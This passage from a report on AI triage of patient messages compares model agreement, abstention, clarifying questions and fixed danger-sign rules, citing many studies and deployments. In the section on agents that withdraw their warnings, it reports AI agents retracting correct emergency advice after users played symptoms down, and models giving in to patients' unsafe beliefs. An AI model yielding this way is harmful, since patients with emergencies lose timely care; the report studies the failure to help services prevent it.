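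This may partly explain why Yamin and colleagues got better results when they asked for the probability of an emergency. Their physician-written cases were probably easier too. The generated conversations included more severely ill patients than a normal emergency department sees, and the simulated patients answered a clinician's questions instead of writing in their own time.

### When two models agree

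A service could also have two models triage each message and pass it to a person when they disagree. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this on 300 real questions from a public medical website. Two researchers, neither acting as a clinician, had checked every label. The models were fairly small or old, and included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

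| Label both models chose | How often it was right, across five pairs | Messages per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% | 47–75 |
| Schedule a visit | 54–63% | 35–61 |
| Urgent review within 24–48 hours | 24–27% | 57–66 |
| Emergency | 45–56% | 18–28 |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 agreed on "urgent" for 66 messages and were wrong about 49 of them. Most of these errors were in the safer direction, since at least 33 of the messages were less urgent than rated and at most 16 could have been emergencies. The models were instructed to choose the higher level when unsure.

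Agreement between models on "self-care" matters most for deciding which messages to file without a person reading them. Each pair of models wrongly agreed on this label for between one and seven messages, none of which was an emergency. Zhou and Li suggest that services could eventually accept such agreement automatically, with audits, while people review every message that looks urgent or that the models disagree on. The agent would then file only 16% to 25% of this sample without a person. The share could be higher in an ordinary inbox, because the researchers deliberately included more messages that looked serious.

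With only 26 emergencies, the sample is far too small to show whether the models meet the limit that Chow's rule sets. The leading models put none of the 26 in the two lowest categories, but they could misplace about one emergency in ten this way and still have got this result by luck. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 "self-care" agreements is urgent, a service would need to check about 3,000 and find no urgent messages.

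Zhou and Li also assumed that people would label every handed-over message correctly. On that assumption, one pair's combined accuracy score was 0.71, up from 0.46 for its better model alone. The pairs disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages. Those messages are likely to be the hardest, so real screeners would make mistakes on them.

Asking one model the same question many times has a different weakness. Derner found that ten answers are often unanimous, and a rule based only on the vote treats all unanimous cases alike. Under such a rule, the robot never carried out a clear instruction with two of the six model set-ups. In triage, all messages with ten votes for "routine" would get the same estimated probability, so the screener would read all of them if it were above 0.1% and none if it were below. Adding graded scores for risk and ambiguity solved the problem in Derner's tests, though each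 decision then took eleven model calls.

### Do models decline when they should?

A simpler design would give the model an "unsure" option. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that leading models of the time often answered questions that had no good answer, such as those with missing information or false assumptions. Larger models were no better at abstaining. Changes that improved reasoning made models more accurate but worse at abstaining, while a carefully written system prompt helped them abstain.

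The models may notice the problem and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, also from 2025, found that reasoning models could detect unanswerable questions but still failed to abstain, and that a two-stage method helped them abstain without harming their reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a change in training also improved abstention, so the weakness doesn't seem inherent in reasoning.

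None of this work is about triage, but the maternal-health study in India gives some idea of what an abstention label can do in triage. If a person had promptly read every message the models labelled "emergency" or "insufficient information", about 84% of English-language emergencies would have reached someone, up from 68%. The models would still have put the rest in the non-emergency group with no sign of doubt.

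### What people do with an agent's doubts

What the agent shows the screener may also affect how they judge a message. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on automated output. They overlook problems that a system fails to flag and follow its incorrect advice. The strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

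In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether withholding doubtful advice helps. They had 259 clinicians from nine American states each decide how to treat nine hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. The cause could be any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each condition called for its own treatment.

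The clinicians worked alone on the first three cases and had AI predictions for the other six. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, they were right 62% of the time without its predictions and 50% when they saw its wrong ones. Showing a second group the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions restored part of the lost accuracy.

But the clinicians in that group left more conditions untreated than they had when working alone, especially if they hadn't used AI in their practice before. They had all confirmed that the message meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues conclude that abstention isn't neutral and that services shouldn't treat it as a default safety measure.

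The test favored the AI in one way, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real agent would also show some wrong predictions with confidence. The clinicians saw the AI's predictions for some conditions and not others, but a triage screener might see only the message, so the effect on screeners could be smaller or larger.

An "uncertain" mark could reassure a screener who assumes that the agent would have escalated a real emergency. If that reassurance raised the share of urgent messages the screener misses from 5% to 10%, the agent's limit for escalating directly should fall from 7.3% to 3.8%, as the table of limits shows.

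A clinic could measure the effect by asking nurses to judge a sample of messages before and after they see the agent's label. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a suitable measure of how often wrong output overturns a correct judgement. An easy precaution would be to show the screener the message first and the label later, or not at all.

### A test on casually worded emergencies

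An agent that is confident the water-tablet message is routine will still file it, so even a careful screener will have no chance to catch it. The studies above measured confidence or agreement across whole sets of cases and did not separate out the emergencies that people described casually or played down.

Clinicians could fill that gap by testing the agent on several hundred confirmed emergencies from real inboxes. For each casually worded message, they would write a plain version with the same facts, and the agent would estimate how likely each version is to be urgent. The most important result would be the share of casual versions that fall below the filing limit. If none of 300 did, the true share would probably be under 1%, and the case for this view would be strong. If the plain versions reached the screener and many of the casual ones didn't, the agent would be abstaining on the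 wrong messages.

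## The case for asking a question before sorting

A nurse who receives an ambiguous message may be no better able to sort it than the agent was. Suppose a patient writes, "been dizzy at work again, any chance of a sick note?" The patient may have skipped lunch or may be having small strokes, and careful reading won't show which. But the patient probably knows something that would settle it, such as whether their speech slurred, and could say so in seconds. Supporters of asking first would have the agent send one short question before it decides where the message goes.

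Patients often leave such facts out of a first message because they don't know which ones matter, according to *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots. The omission can do serious harm. In a case reported by Pulse and investigated by HSSIB, the body that investigates safety incidents in England's health service, a woman with a history of skin cancer sent her practice a second online request that didn't flag that history. The practice triaged the request as routine, and her diagnosis came late. One question might have brought out the history, although software that could read her records wouldn't have needed to ask.

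Suppose a service receives 1,000 vague messages, of which 20 are urgent, and counts one miss as equal to 200 false alarms. Escalating every message produces 980 false alarms. If the agent first asks each writer about a danger sign, perhaps 18 of the 20 urgent writers will confirm it, along with 49 of the other 980. Escalating only those 67 messages produces 49 false alarms and two misses, which together count as 449 false alarms. Asking the question therefore reduces the total by more than half, provided that everyone answers.

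To measure how much answers reveal in their simulated emergency-department conversations, Zhu and colleagues had a simple statistical model predict the urgency level in the hospital's records from the facts known so far. At the start, the model rated all five levels about equally likely. After ten questions and answers, its uncertainty had fallen to about that of a choice among three equally likely levels. Its top prediction was then right 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common level.

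The early questions were the most useful. When 11 language models played the clinician, uncertainty fell far more between the second and sixth questions than between the sixth and tenth.

### Which question to ask

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) sensibly tells models to choose the question whose answer is most likely to distinguish among the possible recommendations. "How long have you been dizzy?" is a natural response to the sick-note request, but most answers would leave the recommendation unchanged. A yes to "Did your face, speech, arms or legs feel different?" could change the recommendation to emergency care.

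The question also has to identify enough of the urgent cases that a "no" brings the chance of an urgent problem below 0.5%, the level at which the agent should escalate. In the calculation above, 933 writers say no and two of them have urgent problems, which is a 0.21% chance. If only 14 of the 20 urgent writers had confirmed the danger sign, a "no" would leave a 0.64% chance, and the agent would have to escalate whatever the answer was.

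*MedClarify* (2026) describes an agent that asks follow-up questions to reach a diagnosis, and reports that the agent was more accurate when it tailored its questions to the case. Choosing the question expected to reduce uncertainty most worked less well than a method that also considered how diseases are related.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models choose between making a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and handing the case to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic patients, each described at four levels of completeness. In 137 of the 200 resulting cases, the models did not all choose the same action.

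Yang and Wu then compared the facts that one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, chose to ask for with facts picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after its own question and 57.1% of the time after a random fact, but its diagnoses were about equally accurate either way, at 64.8% and 66.7%. The test is too small to settle the matter and concerned diagnosis instead of urgency, but it raises the possibility that asking makes a model readier to decide without making it more reliable.

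Even recent models depend heavily on what patients volunteer. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), OpenAI's three GPT-6 models scored between 9 and 12 points lower with simulated patients who were less forthcoming. In one conversation, the model stayed focused, as the patient had asked, but never obtained some of the missing medical history. Someone who mentions breathlessness in passing while asking for a refill may well be a less forthcoming patient too.

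### Models often advise before they ask

Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-BENCH*, tested whether models know when a description is too thin to act on. They built 500 cases from medical conversations and patients' questions, and revealed each patient's story in up to three stages. At each stage, the model saw only what the patient had disclosed so far and wrote a reply. GPT-5.5 then classified the reply as one of four actions:

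- ask for missing information
- recommend self-care or monitoring
- recommend non-urgent professional care
- recommend urgent care

The main test covered 11 models and 269 stages from 123 cases. Each model worked once from the patient's words alone and once with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The overall score (macro-F1) combines precision and sensitivity for each action and weights the four actions equally.

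| | Patient's words alone | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score out of 100, lowest to highest model | 31.2–50.4 | 46.9–63.4 |
| Asked when asking was right | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Recommended non-urgent care when asking was right | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| Recommended urgent care when that was right | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The models were much better at identifying urgent descriptions than incomplete ones. The instruction raised the scores of ten models but also made premature advice to see a doctor more common. A patient who receives that advice may book a routine appointment and never mention the symptom that would have changed the advice.

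Hua and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. The reply from ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, begins with advice to sit or lie down, sip water and avoid driving. It then lists more than a dozen signs that would call for an ambulance, followed by common harmless causes. Its questions come only at the end and cover whether the room is spinning and whether the user has eaten, can walk steadily, or has symptoms such as numbness or slurred speech.

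Hua and colleagues say the right action was to ask for the missing information and add a brief safety precaution. A user who then reported weakness on one side would need emergency care, while self-care might be enough for one who had skipped a meal and recovered quickly. A dizzy person could easily stop reading before reaching the questions.

Still, the reply isn't reckless, since someone with slurred speech would find the correct instruction in it. The benchmark allows only one right action per stage, so the classifier had to label each mixed reply by its main action. Two people checked a sample of the labels, and one agreed with the classifier 95% of the time and the other 85%. A limit on reply length may also have cut off some closing questions, particularly when the models weren't told to be brief.

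The test's design therefore partly explains the low rate of asking. The instruction didn't list the four actions either, and a clinic could tell its agent that asking is an option. But the benchmark's patients always disclose the next fact, and real patients may not.

### A bank agent that asks

Support desks can ask questions more easily than clinics because many of their customers are already in a live chat. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the British bank NatWest built for reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. A customer might write, "theres a payment i dont recognise, prob just me being daft." The right team depends on whether a stranger made the payment, someone tricked the customer into making it, or the customer has forgotten a purchase.

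The agent asks targeted questions, summarises the main facts and classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. Its instructions include the bank's policies and the order in which to ask the questions. A second model checks for reasons to end the chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable or a request to stop. If it finds one, it directs the customer to a more suitable route, such as a phone line to a specialist team. The second model's precision and sensitivity both exceeded 90% in tests built around trigger phrases, but a customer who hides their distress may not use any of those phrases.

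Atreya and colleagues compared the agent's accuracy with that of the bank's old phone menu. In preliminary tests, language models played the customers, using about 3,000 cases based on transcripts of real phone calls. The gain was 30.6% with GPT-5 and between 20.0% and 28.4% with four other models. When the bank's experts tried the agent, the gain was 16.0%.

The simulated customers may have been unusually easy to question, because the callers in the transcripts had probably already explained themselves to bank staff. The simulations could therefore draw on facts that a person typing a first message might not think to give. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of asking, because Atreya and colleagues report no test in which the same agent sorted customers' first messages without a follow-up. Some of the gain may come from replacing a phone menu with a language model.

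### Agents that withdraw their warnings

When an agent asks a question, the person who wrote the message can play down the danger in their reply. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) found in *SIM-UT* that this can undo a correct decision. They tested three deployed WhatsApp agents: one for hearing health in South Africa, one for diabetes and lifestyle coaching in Kenya, and one that screens people in India for a breathing-exercise programme. Each ran on MedGemma and on either ChatGPT or Claude. Another language model played users based on the services' real populations, in conversations of up to ten exchanges.

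The agents often recognised an emergency and told the user to get help, then withdrew the warning when the user minimised it.

| Emergency | User's minimisation | Agent's reply before changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced fetal movements at 32 weeks | "Babies sleep a lot, don't they?" | A couple of small movements "can be normal" |
| Vaginal bleeding at 18 weeks | It was only from sex and has stopped | Light spotting is "usually not a problem" |
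| Suspected meningitis in a child | He is less bothered by the light now | The infection may be clearing up, "which is wonderful news" |

In Kenya, the agent initially maintained its warning in only 2 of the 9 scenarios where users played down their symptoms. After changes to the prompts and the surrounding software, both the ChatGPT and MedGemma versions maintained it in every such scenario. In the bleeding case, the user said that the amount was tiny, the bleeding had basically stopped and she had no pain. She also worried about wasting the hospital's time, wanted to wait for her partner and cited reassurance from the internet, but the agent kept telling her to go to hospital.

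The South African result was less satisfactory. The revised agent refused seven times to say that the child with suspected meningitis could wait until morning, but it still under-triaged the child, never recommending anything more urgent than a "clinic or pharmacy soon".

Some failures that looked like the model giving in came from the software around it. Mittal and colleagues found four faults in the Kenyan system:

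1. The agent's memory covered everything from one WhatsApp contact, so each test scenario inherited details from the one before. The agent once addressed a farmer as a new mother.
2. The system could close a session when the user wrote "thanks" or "sawa" (Swahili for "OK"), even with a safety concern unresolved. One session about high blood pressure after childbirth ended this way.
3. Sending a case for clinician review ended the session and returned the user to the main menu. When one user then disclosed voices telling her to harm her baby, her message reached the menu instead of the agent or a person.
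4. The routing criteria no longer matched the agent's instructions. The emergency route listed no pregnancy or postpartum triggers, so some emergencies went to the slower clinician-review route.

The first fault mainly spoiled the tests, although relatives who share a phone could run into it too. The other three, which better prompts didn't fix, could leave a real user without help even if the model judged every message correctly.

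The improvement warrants caution. Mittal and Mundhra work for UserTrace, which offers the simulation tool, and other authors work for the organisations running the agents or the platform hosting them. The Kenyan scenarios grew from 15 to 55 over four rounds and the South African ones from 19 to 37, so scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable. The memory fault also affected the first three Kenyan rounds. The team revised the agents in response to failures in these simulations, so the perfect final result doesn't show how the agents would handle new forms of minimisation.

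Joy and Farhan (2026) provide independent evidence of the basic problem. In *MedPRESS*, they put 20 models through 600 scripted conversations in which a patient defends an unsafe belief. On average, the models agreed with the belief in 5.9% of replies to the first message. This rose to 58.5% after the patient appealed to personal experience and 75.7% by the fifth message. The models were most prone to giving in when the conversation was about symptoms and whether to seek care. Telling them not to give in reduced unsafe agreement across all five turns from about 58% to 44%.

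These scripts are harsher than most casual messages, because the patient ends by demanding agreement. Most of the models were also small or old. GPT-5.4 Mini did best, but half of its conversations still included at least one reply that agreed with the unsafe belief.

An agent that recognises someone is playing down a problem may still misjudge its urgency. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), seven open models from 2024 assessed simulated patients who reported symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By mid-conversation, the strongest models assigned about an 80% probability to the patient's true style, but they didn't reliably use this to correct their urgency ratings.

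Conversation could also make the ratings worse. Even when patients reported accurately, five of the seven models gave the correct urgency level a lower probability after a conversation than after reading the same facts. The two largest models showed no clear difference, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

### When nobody answers

An agent can send its question within seconds, but portals and online forms aren't built for quick exchanges. For *Unintended consequences of online consultations*, Turner, Morris and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 patients and 18 staff about online requests to English family doctors. Practices typically promised a response the next working day, and patients had little opportunity for back-and-forth. One doctor who didn't understand a patient's written history gave her an appointment for the following day instead of exchanging messages with her.

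Patients may not realise how slow e-consultations can be. *Patients’ Use of e-Consultations as an Alternative to Other General Practitioner Services*, a survey of 13,011 users, reports that 68.7% expected a reply within 24 hours, while the guidance for doctors allowed five days. A patient who expects a reply tomorrow has no reason to check for a question tonight, and one who is having a stroke may be unable to answer it.

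Whether asking is worthwhile can depend on how the agent handles writers who don't answer. The table uses the same 1,000 vague messages, on the assumption that urgent and non-urgent writers are equally likely not to answer.

| Policy | Urgent messages missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything without asking | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Ask, and everyone answers | 2 | 49 | 449 |
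| Ask, 30% don't answer, leave those in the ordinary queue | 7.4 | 34 | 1,514 |
| Ask, 30% don't answer, escalate those | 1.4 | 328 | 608 |

If the agent leaves a message in the ordinary queue when the writer doesn't answer its question, asking becomes worse than escalating everything once about 15% of writers fail to reply. That threshold would be lower if the sickest people were the least likely to answer. Escalating the messages of writers who don't reply keeps most of the benefit of asking.

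Asking too many questions could also make people give up. In *What helps patients access web-based services in primary care?*, patients described the emergency-screening questions on online forms as "irrelevant" and "repetitive", and some found the number of questions especially hard to manage while unwell. A single question about what the person wrote should be easier to tolerate than a fixed list of screening questions.

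### Escalate first, then ask

The safest way to ask is to escalate the message provisionally. The agent puts a possibly urgent message in the responders' queue at once, marks it as awaiting an answer, and then sends the question. A slow reply therefore doesn't delay help. The process would work like this:

1. The agent rates the first message and records the facts behind the rating.
2. If no answer could make the situation safe, as with bleeding at 18 weeks, the agent escalates the message and tells the writer what to do now. It doesn't make help depend on a question.
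3. If an answer could change the decision, the agent escalates provisionally and asks one question, along with a line about when to call an ambulance.
4. The message stays with the responders unless the answer contains a new fact that would have lowered the original rating.

The last condition requires more than a new fact. Mittal and colleagues describe their users as minimising without adding clinical information, but "it's basically stopped" and "less bothered by the light" do report something new. Neither fact makes bleeding in pregnancy or suspected meningitis safe. The agent should therefore consider whether a clinician would have rated the first message less urgent if it had included the new fact. These are some possible replies to the question about the sick-note request.

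| Reply | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| "speech went a bit slurry but its fine now" | Confirm the escalation and tell the writer to call an ambulance |
| "no, none of that. only when i stand up quick, and i hadnt eaten" | Return the request to the ordinary queue |
| "honestly im fine, just need the note" | Leave it with the responders |
| "thanks!" | Leave it with the responders and keep the conversation open |
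| No reply | Leave it with the responders, who can phone |

The model that talks to the writer shouldn't be able to lower the urgency by itself. Ordinary code could store the level, while a separate model rates a plain list of the facts without seeing the conversation. Results from Samanta and colleagues give this separation some support, since most of their models judged urgency better when they simply read the facts. But the researchers prepared those facts carefully. A model that compiles the list from a real conversation could leave out the important one, so a service would need to test that step too.

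The repaired Kenyan system comes closest to this design. When the agent sends a case for clinician review, the system records the concern, notifies the clinical team and moves the conversation to a queue for human operators. The agent can resume later with the concern still open, but the session can't close until someone resolves it. The Indian agent handles missing facts in a similar way. It asks one to three questions and is supposed to refer the person to a clinician if the facts about chest pain or a medicine remain unclear. Over two rounds of testing with the same 43 scenarios, its accuracy rose from 86% to 92%, and unsafe enrolments fell from four to none.

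Provisional escalation saves staff time only when the answer arrives before someone opens the message. If 30% of writers didn't reply, the total cost in the example would be 608 if every answer came in time and 980 if none did. The saving would be small for a team that opens flagged messages within two minutes and larger for one with a long queue. A service could have responders wait briefly for an answer before opening the vaguest messages, but that would bring back some of the delay.

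Asking doesn't help with a message that the agent has confidently read as routine, such as the water-tablet request, unless the agent questions everyone who wants a refill.

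## The case for fixed danger-sign rules outside the model

A written rule could catch the water-tablet message even if the agent was confident that it was routine. The rule might escalate any message in which someone who takes diuretics reports breathlessness when lying flat. It would run in ordinary code, separately from the model, so the model's estimate of one in 10,000 couldn't keep the message in the queue.

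Supporters point out that medicine already has danger signs, such as a seizure in pregnancy, that call for action whatever else is true. If reassurance from the patient shouldn't change what a clinician does, there is little to gain from letting a model weigh the danger sign against the tone of the message. Staff can also read a rule, object to it and test it, and it will give the same result every time it receives the same facts. A patient who later writes "I'm sure it's fine" can't cancel the rule's warning, whereas the WhatsApp agents withdrew their warnings after this kind of reassurance.

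Rules may also catch extra emergencies with fewer false alarms than a lower threshold would. In the running example, adding rules to setting B would be better than switching to setting A if the rules caught the same three extra emergencies a day and fired on less than about 8% of the harmless messages that B doesn't flag.

All of this assumes that the software can tell when a message contains the danger sign.

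### Matching keywords

The simplest rules look for particular words, such as "chest pain". Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Sorting patient messages automatically* (2017) describes an early study in which Robert Cronin and colleagues compared rules based on typical words and phrases with classifiers that learned from examples. They used 3,253 portal messages that people had classified by hand. The learned classifiers did far better, according to Medical Xpress (2017). But the task was to sort messages into broad topics such as "medical" and "logistical", and detecting one danger sign is a narrower task.

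Keywords can fail at the narrower job too. *Development of a keyword library for capturing PRO-CTCAE-focused “symptom talk” in oncology conversations* describes a list of symptom words for conversations between cancer patients and clinicians. The list missed "things will just run through", which meant diarrhea, and wrongly flagged "deep breaths" during a physical exam. Tools built around correct spelling also often fail to recognise words such as "byopsi", "methastasis" and "hooooooot flash", according to *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text*. In the Medicaid sample, Basu and colleagues found abbreviations in 24.5% of messages.

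A longer list of danger-sign phrases catches more paraphrases but also more harmless mentions. *Natural Language Processing-Based Triage of Superficial Soft Tissue Ultrasound Reports* reports that adding a pattern-matching layer to a language model produced more urgent labels but also more false positives, so the researchers left it out. Clinicians wrote those ultrasound reports, and the wording of patients' messages probably varies more.

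### Having a model find the facts

A service can instead have a language model find the symptoms and let fixed rules decide what to do about them. Noora Health, a non-profit that supports families in India after they leave hospital, receives more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp. Its first triage agent gave a model a list of danger signs and asked it whether each message was an emergency. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, describe the replacement, called TRACE:

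1. Gemini 2.5 Flash translates the message into English. Families write in seven languages, usually in Roman letters, which can cause sorting errors of their own.
2. The model extracts symptoms using a vocabulary in which clinicians mapped 745 phrasings to 184 standard symptoms. "Baby is not moving" and "bachcha move nahi kar raha" both become "reduced fetal movement". The model also extracts context, such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age.
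3. Ordinary code applies the clinicians' rules to the symptoms, the context, the patient's stored profile and the care programme the patient belongs to.
4. If the rules indicate an emergency, a nurse sees the flag and can override it.

The clinicians prepared 231 rules. Of these, 141 require only one symptom, such as a seizure, and the other 90 also require a second symptom or a particular context. In routine pregnancy care, for example, burning urination is an emergency only with a fever, and reduced fetal movement only from the second trimester onwards.

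Models often recognise a fact but assign it the wrong urgency. This design takes the urgency decision away from the model, which in TRACE only has to report the fact.

### One message, three methods

Suppose a pregnant patient writes, "Can I move my scan to Friday? 30 weeks now. Baby's having a lazy couple of days, hardly a kick since Tuesday, but no bleeding or anything." She needs a check that day because reduced movement can mean the baby is in trouble. Suppose another patient writes, "Can I move my scan to Friday? My sister's baby stopped moving at 30 weeks so I get nervous, but mine never stops kicking." Her message isn't urgent.

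| Method | "Hardly a kick since Tuesday" | "My sister's baby stopped moving" |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Misses the danger unless someone has listed "hardly a kick"; may fire on "bleeding" | Raises a false alarm on "stopped moving" |
| Extraction plus rules | Escalates if the model extracts "reduced fetal movement", but not if it reads "lazy" as small talk | Raises a false alarm if the model attributes the sister's history to the patient |
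| Model alone | May notice the danger and still treat the message as an appointment request | Probably leaves it in the queue, though a very cautious prompt could change that |

If the keyword rule matches "no bleeding", it escalates the urgent message by accident. The nurse may see that the patient isn't bleeding and dismiss the alert. A programmer could make the rule ignore words after "no", but the agent would then miss the message.

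Extracting symptoms from messages reintroduces reading errors. A user of the Indian service asked what to do about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded breathing difficulty as the mother's symptom, which triggered a false alarm. *Automated System to Capture Patient Symptoms From Multitype Japanese Clinical Texts* describes a similar mistake, in which software read a warning that a medicine could cause nerve damage as a report of nerve damage. The software could also miss expressions that imitate a sound or sensation.

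Some papers describe a system's emergency step as fixed even though it depends on a model's reading of the message. In *MAGR-TCM*, a Chinese system for gynaecology questions, an emergency block overrides everything else, but only after another agent has identified a red flag. If that agent misses a danger sign the patient mentioned, the block doesn't fire.

### How much the Indian rules helped

Jagga and colleagues tested the old and new agents on 427 real messages, of which Noora Health's clinicians classed 147 as emergencies. They also tested a version that put the full rules in the model's prompt and let the model decide. All three used the same model and translations. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

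| Agent | Emergencies missed, of 147 | False alarms, of 280 | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs | 64 | 44 | 56.5% | 65.4% |
| Model with the rules in its prompt | 24 | 87 | 83.7% | 58.6% |
| Extraction plus rules (TRACE) | 28 | 73 | 81.0% | 62.0% |

Writing down the clinicians' rules made a large difference, but moving them outside the model did not clearly improve accuracy. TRACE missed four more emergencies and raised 14 fewer false alarms than the version with the rules in its prompt. These differences are within the margin of error. If they are real, the prompt version is better for any service that considers a miss more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

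Some of the apparent errors may also be disagreements about what counts as an emergency. Two clinicians independently labelled every message and agreed on 83% of them. For the rest, the senior clinician's label was final.

The better argument for TRACE is that staff can find out why it made a mistake. They can check whether the translation was wrong, the model missed a symptom, the context was wrong or the clinicians hadn't written the necessary rule. Clinicians can then correct a rule themselves, while engineers help with extraction errors. Excluding translation, TRACE costs about 0.093 cents per message, compared with 0.060 cents for the prompt version, a difference of about $17 a month at 50,000 messages.

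Noora Health launched TRACE in June 2026. TRACE has since triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of these flags as false alarms, whereas 38% of its flags in the test were false. Live messages seem to be easier to triage, since TRACE flagged a larger share of the harmless messages in the test (26%) than of all live messages. But busy nurses may also leave some false alarms unmarked, and Jagga and colleagues trust the clinicians' labels more.

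The nurses didn't report more missed emergencies than before, but this is only mildly reassuring because the old agent missed 44% of emergencies in the test. Noora Health plans a randomised trial of its whole WhatsApp service, which should give better evidence on whether patients benefit.

### Giving the model knowledge to look up

Another approach gives the model written medical knowledge but still lets it make the decision. *Detecting Emergencies in Patient Portal Messages* (Siru Liu, Aileen Wright and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on 1,020 messages at Vanderbilt. The methods ranged from prompting alone to retrieving information from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between concepts. The method that searched across the whole graph scored highest on both measures, with 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

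With those figures, an agent in the running example would catch 49 of the 50 daily emergencies and raise about 100 false alarms, which is better than setting A or B on both counts. The number of false alarms could be anywhere from about 50 to 150, because any specificity from 98.5% to 99.5% would be rounded to 99%.

Retrieval didn't work nearly as well in the Medicaid study. Basu and colleagues tested it with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and also tested rule-based guardrails, but none met both of the study's 80% targets. The study's hazards included behavioural and environmental dangers as well as physical emergencies, which may explain part of the gap. The Vanderbilt researchers recommend testing their system in real clinical use.

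Written guidance also seems to help in emergency departments. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong gave a model both guideline-based rules and past cases. Its triage errors scored 13.7 per 100 patients on a weighted index of harm, compared with 20.3 for a model with only a prompt and 19.5 for nurses. The result doesn't show how much the rules contributed, because the model also had the past cases.

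A model with good reference material can still miss an obvious danger sign. In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, a system that combined a knowledge graph with document search correctly handled 12 of 14 life-threatening questions from surgical patients. The two it missed were about a hot, swollen, painful leg, which could mean a blood clot, and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm. Clinicians could easily write a rule for either, which is a good reason to run some fixed rules alongside even a strong model.

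### When patients enter the facts themselves

A service can avoid having to interpret casual wording by having patients answer set questions. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, looked for prospective studies of triage software with real primary-care patients. Only four qualified, and all four tested rule-based tools or decision trees.

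Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the studies defined it differently. A Finnish symptom checker used by 877 patients had the highest rate. It often recommended less urgent care than a nurse did, but the researchers considered only 21 of its recommendations potentially unsafe and found no harm to safety when they reviewed them. A Canadian tool caught all ten emergencies among its patients. A Dutch app under-triaged 14 of 126 people, none of whom had life-threatening symptoms.

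These results are fairly reassuring about rules applied to clear answers. They don't show that rules can detect danger in a casual message, because none of the tools interpreted free text. The studies compared the tools with clinicians or later hospital visits, and didn't systematically assess harm to patients.

### Dangers that no rule lists

A gap in the rules causes the same failure every time. One message to the Indian service reported that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule covered only patients in the high-risk pregnancy programme, and this patient was in the general one. Another family wrote that the operation date had passed and nine months were complete. The vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy, so TRACE had nothing to match.

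Clinicians can't list every dangerous combination. The 184 symptoms make 16,836 possible pairs, even before accounting for the stage of pregnancy or a baby's age. Noora Health's clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch, increasing the total by about 21%. These additions show that clinicians can correct the rules quickly, but also that the original set left out a lot. Someone has to look for gaps like the one in the Kenyan agent's emergency route, which had no pregnancy triggers.

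Finding symptoms reliably takes work too. *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* describes 26 rounds of evaluation on notes from patients with blood clots, covering 17,585 sentences. In one kind of error, a misspelling of "denies" made the software record a symptom the patient had said they didn't have.

Adding a phrase or symptom to the vocabulary could change how TRACE reads messages, because the model uses the vocabulary as a reference. Staff should retest extraction after such changes, using both casual descriptions of danger and harmless mentions. Adding a rule for a symptom already in the vocabulary doesn't affect extraction, but staff should check any new rule for false alarms. One of the Indian rules fired on any prolonged bleeding after childbirth, and the clinicians proposed narrowing it.

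The larger weakness is that TRACE treats a message as non-urgent when no emergency rule fires. A safer agent would escalate if a rule fired or if the model's estimate of urgency was above the threshold, so that rules could raise the urgency but never lower it. In the Indian test, escalating every message that either TRACE or the prompt version flagged would have missed at most 24 emergencies, with between 87 and 160 false alarms.

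A support desk could use the same arrangement to get around the limit of one label per message. Any report of a product overheating, smoking, scorching or swelling would alert the safety team, and the ticket would still go to billing or refunds. The customer with the browning plug would get both the invoice and a warning to unplug the heater.

### Emergencies on non-emergency phone lines

Police departments face a similar problem when AI answers their non-emergency phone lines. In Sparks, Nevada, an assistant answers every call to the non-emergency number and sends potentially life-threatening ones to a 911 dispatcher, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*. *Ohio Police Department Lets AI Answer Non-Emergency Calls* (2025) describes Akron's assistant, Ava, which sends dispatchers both emergencies and calls it can't resolve.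 Staff review the details Ava collects before officers respond.

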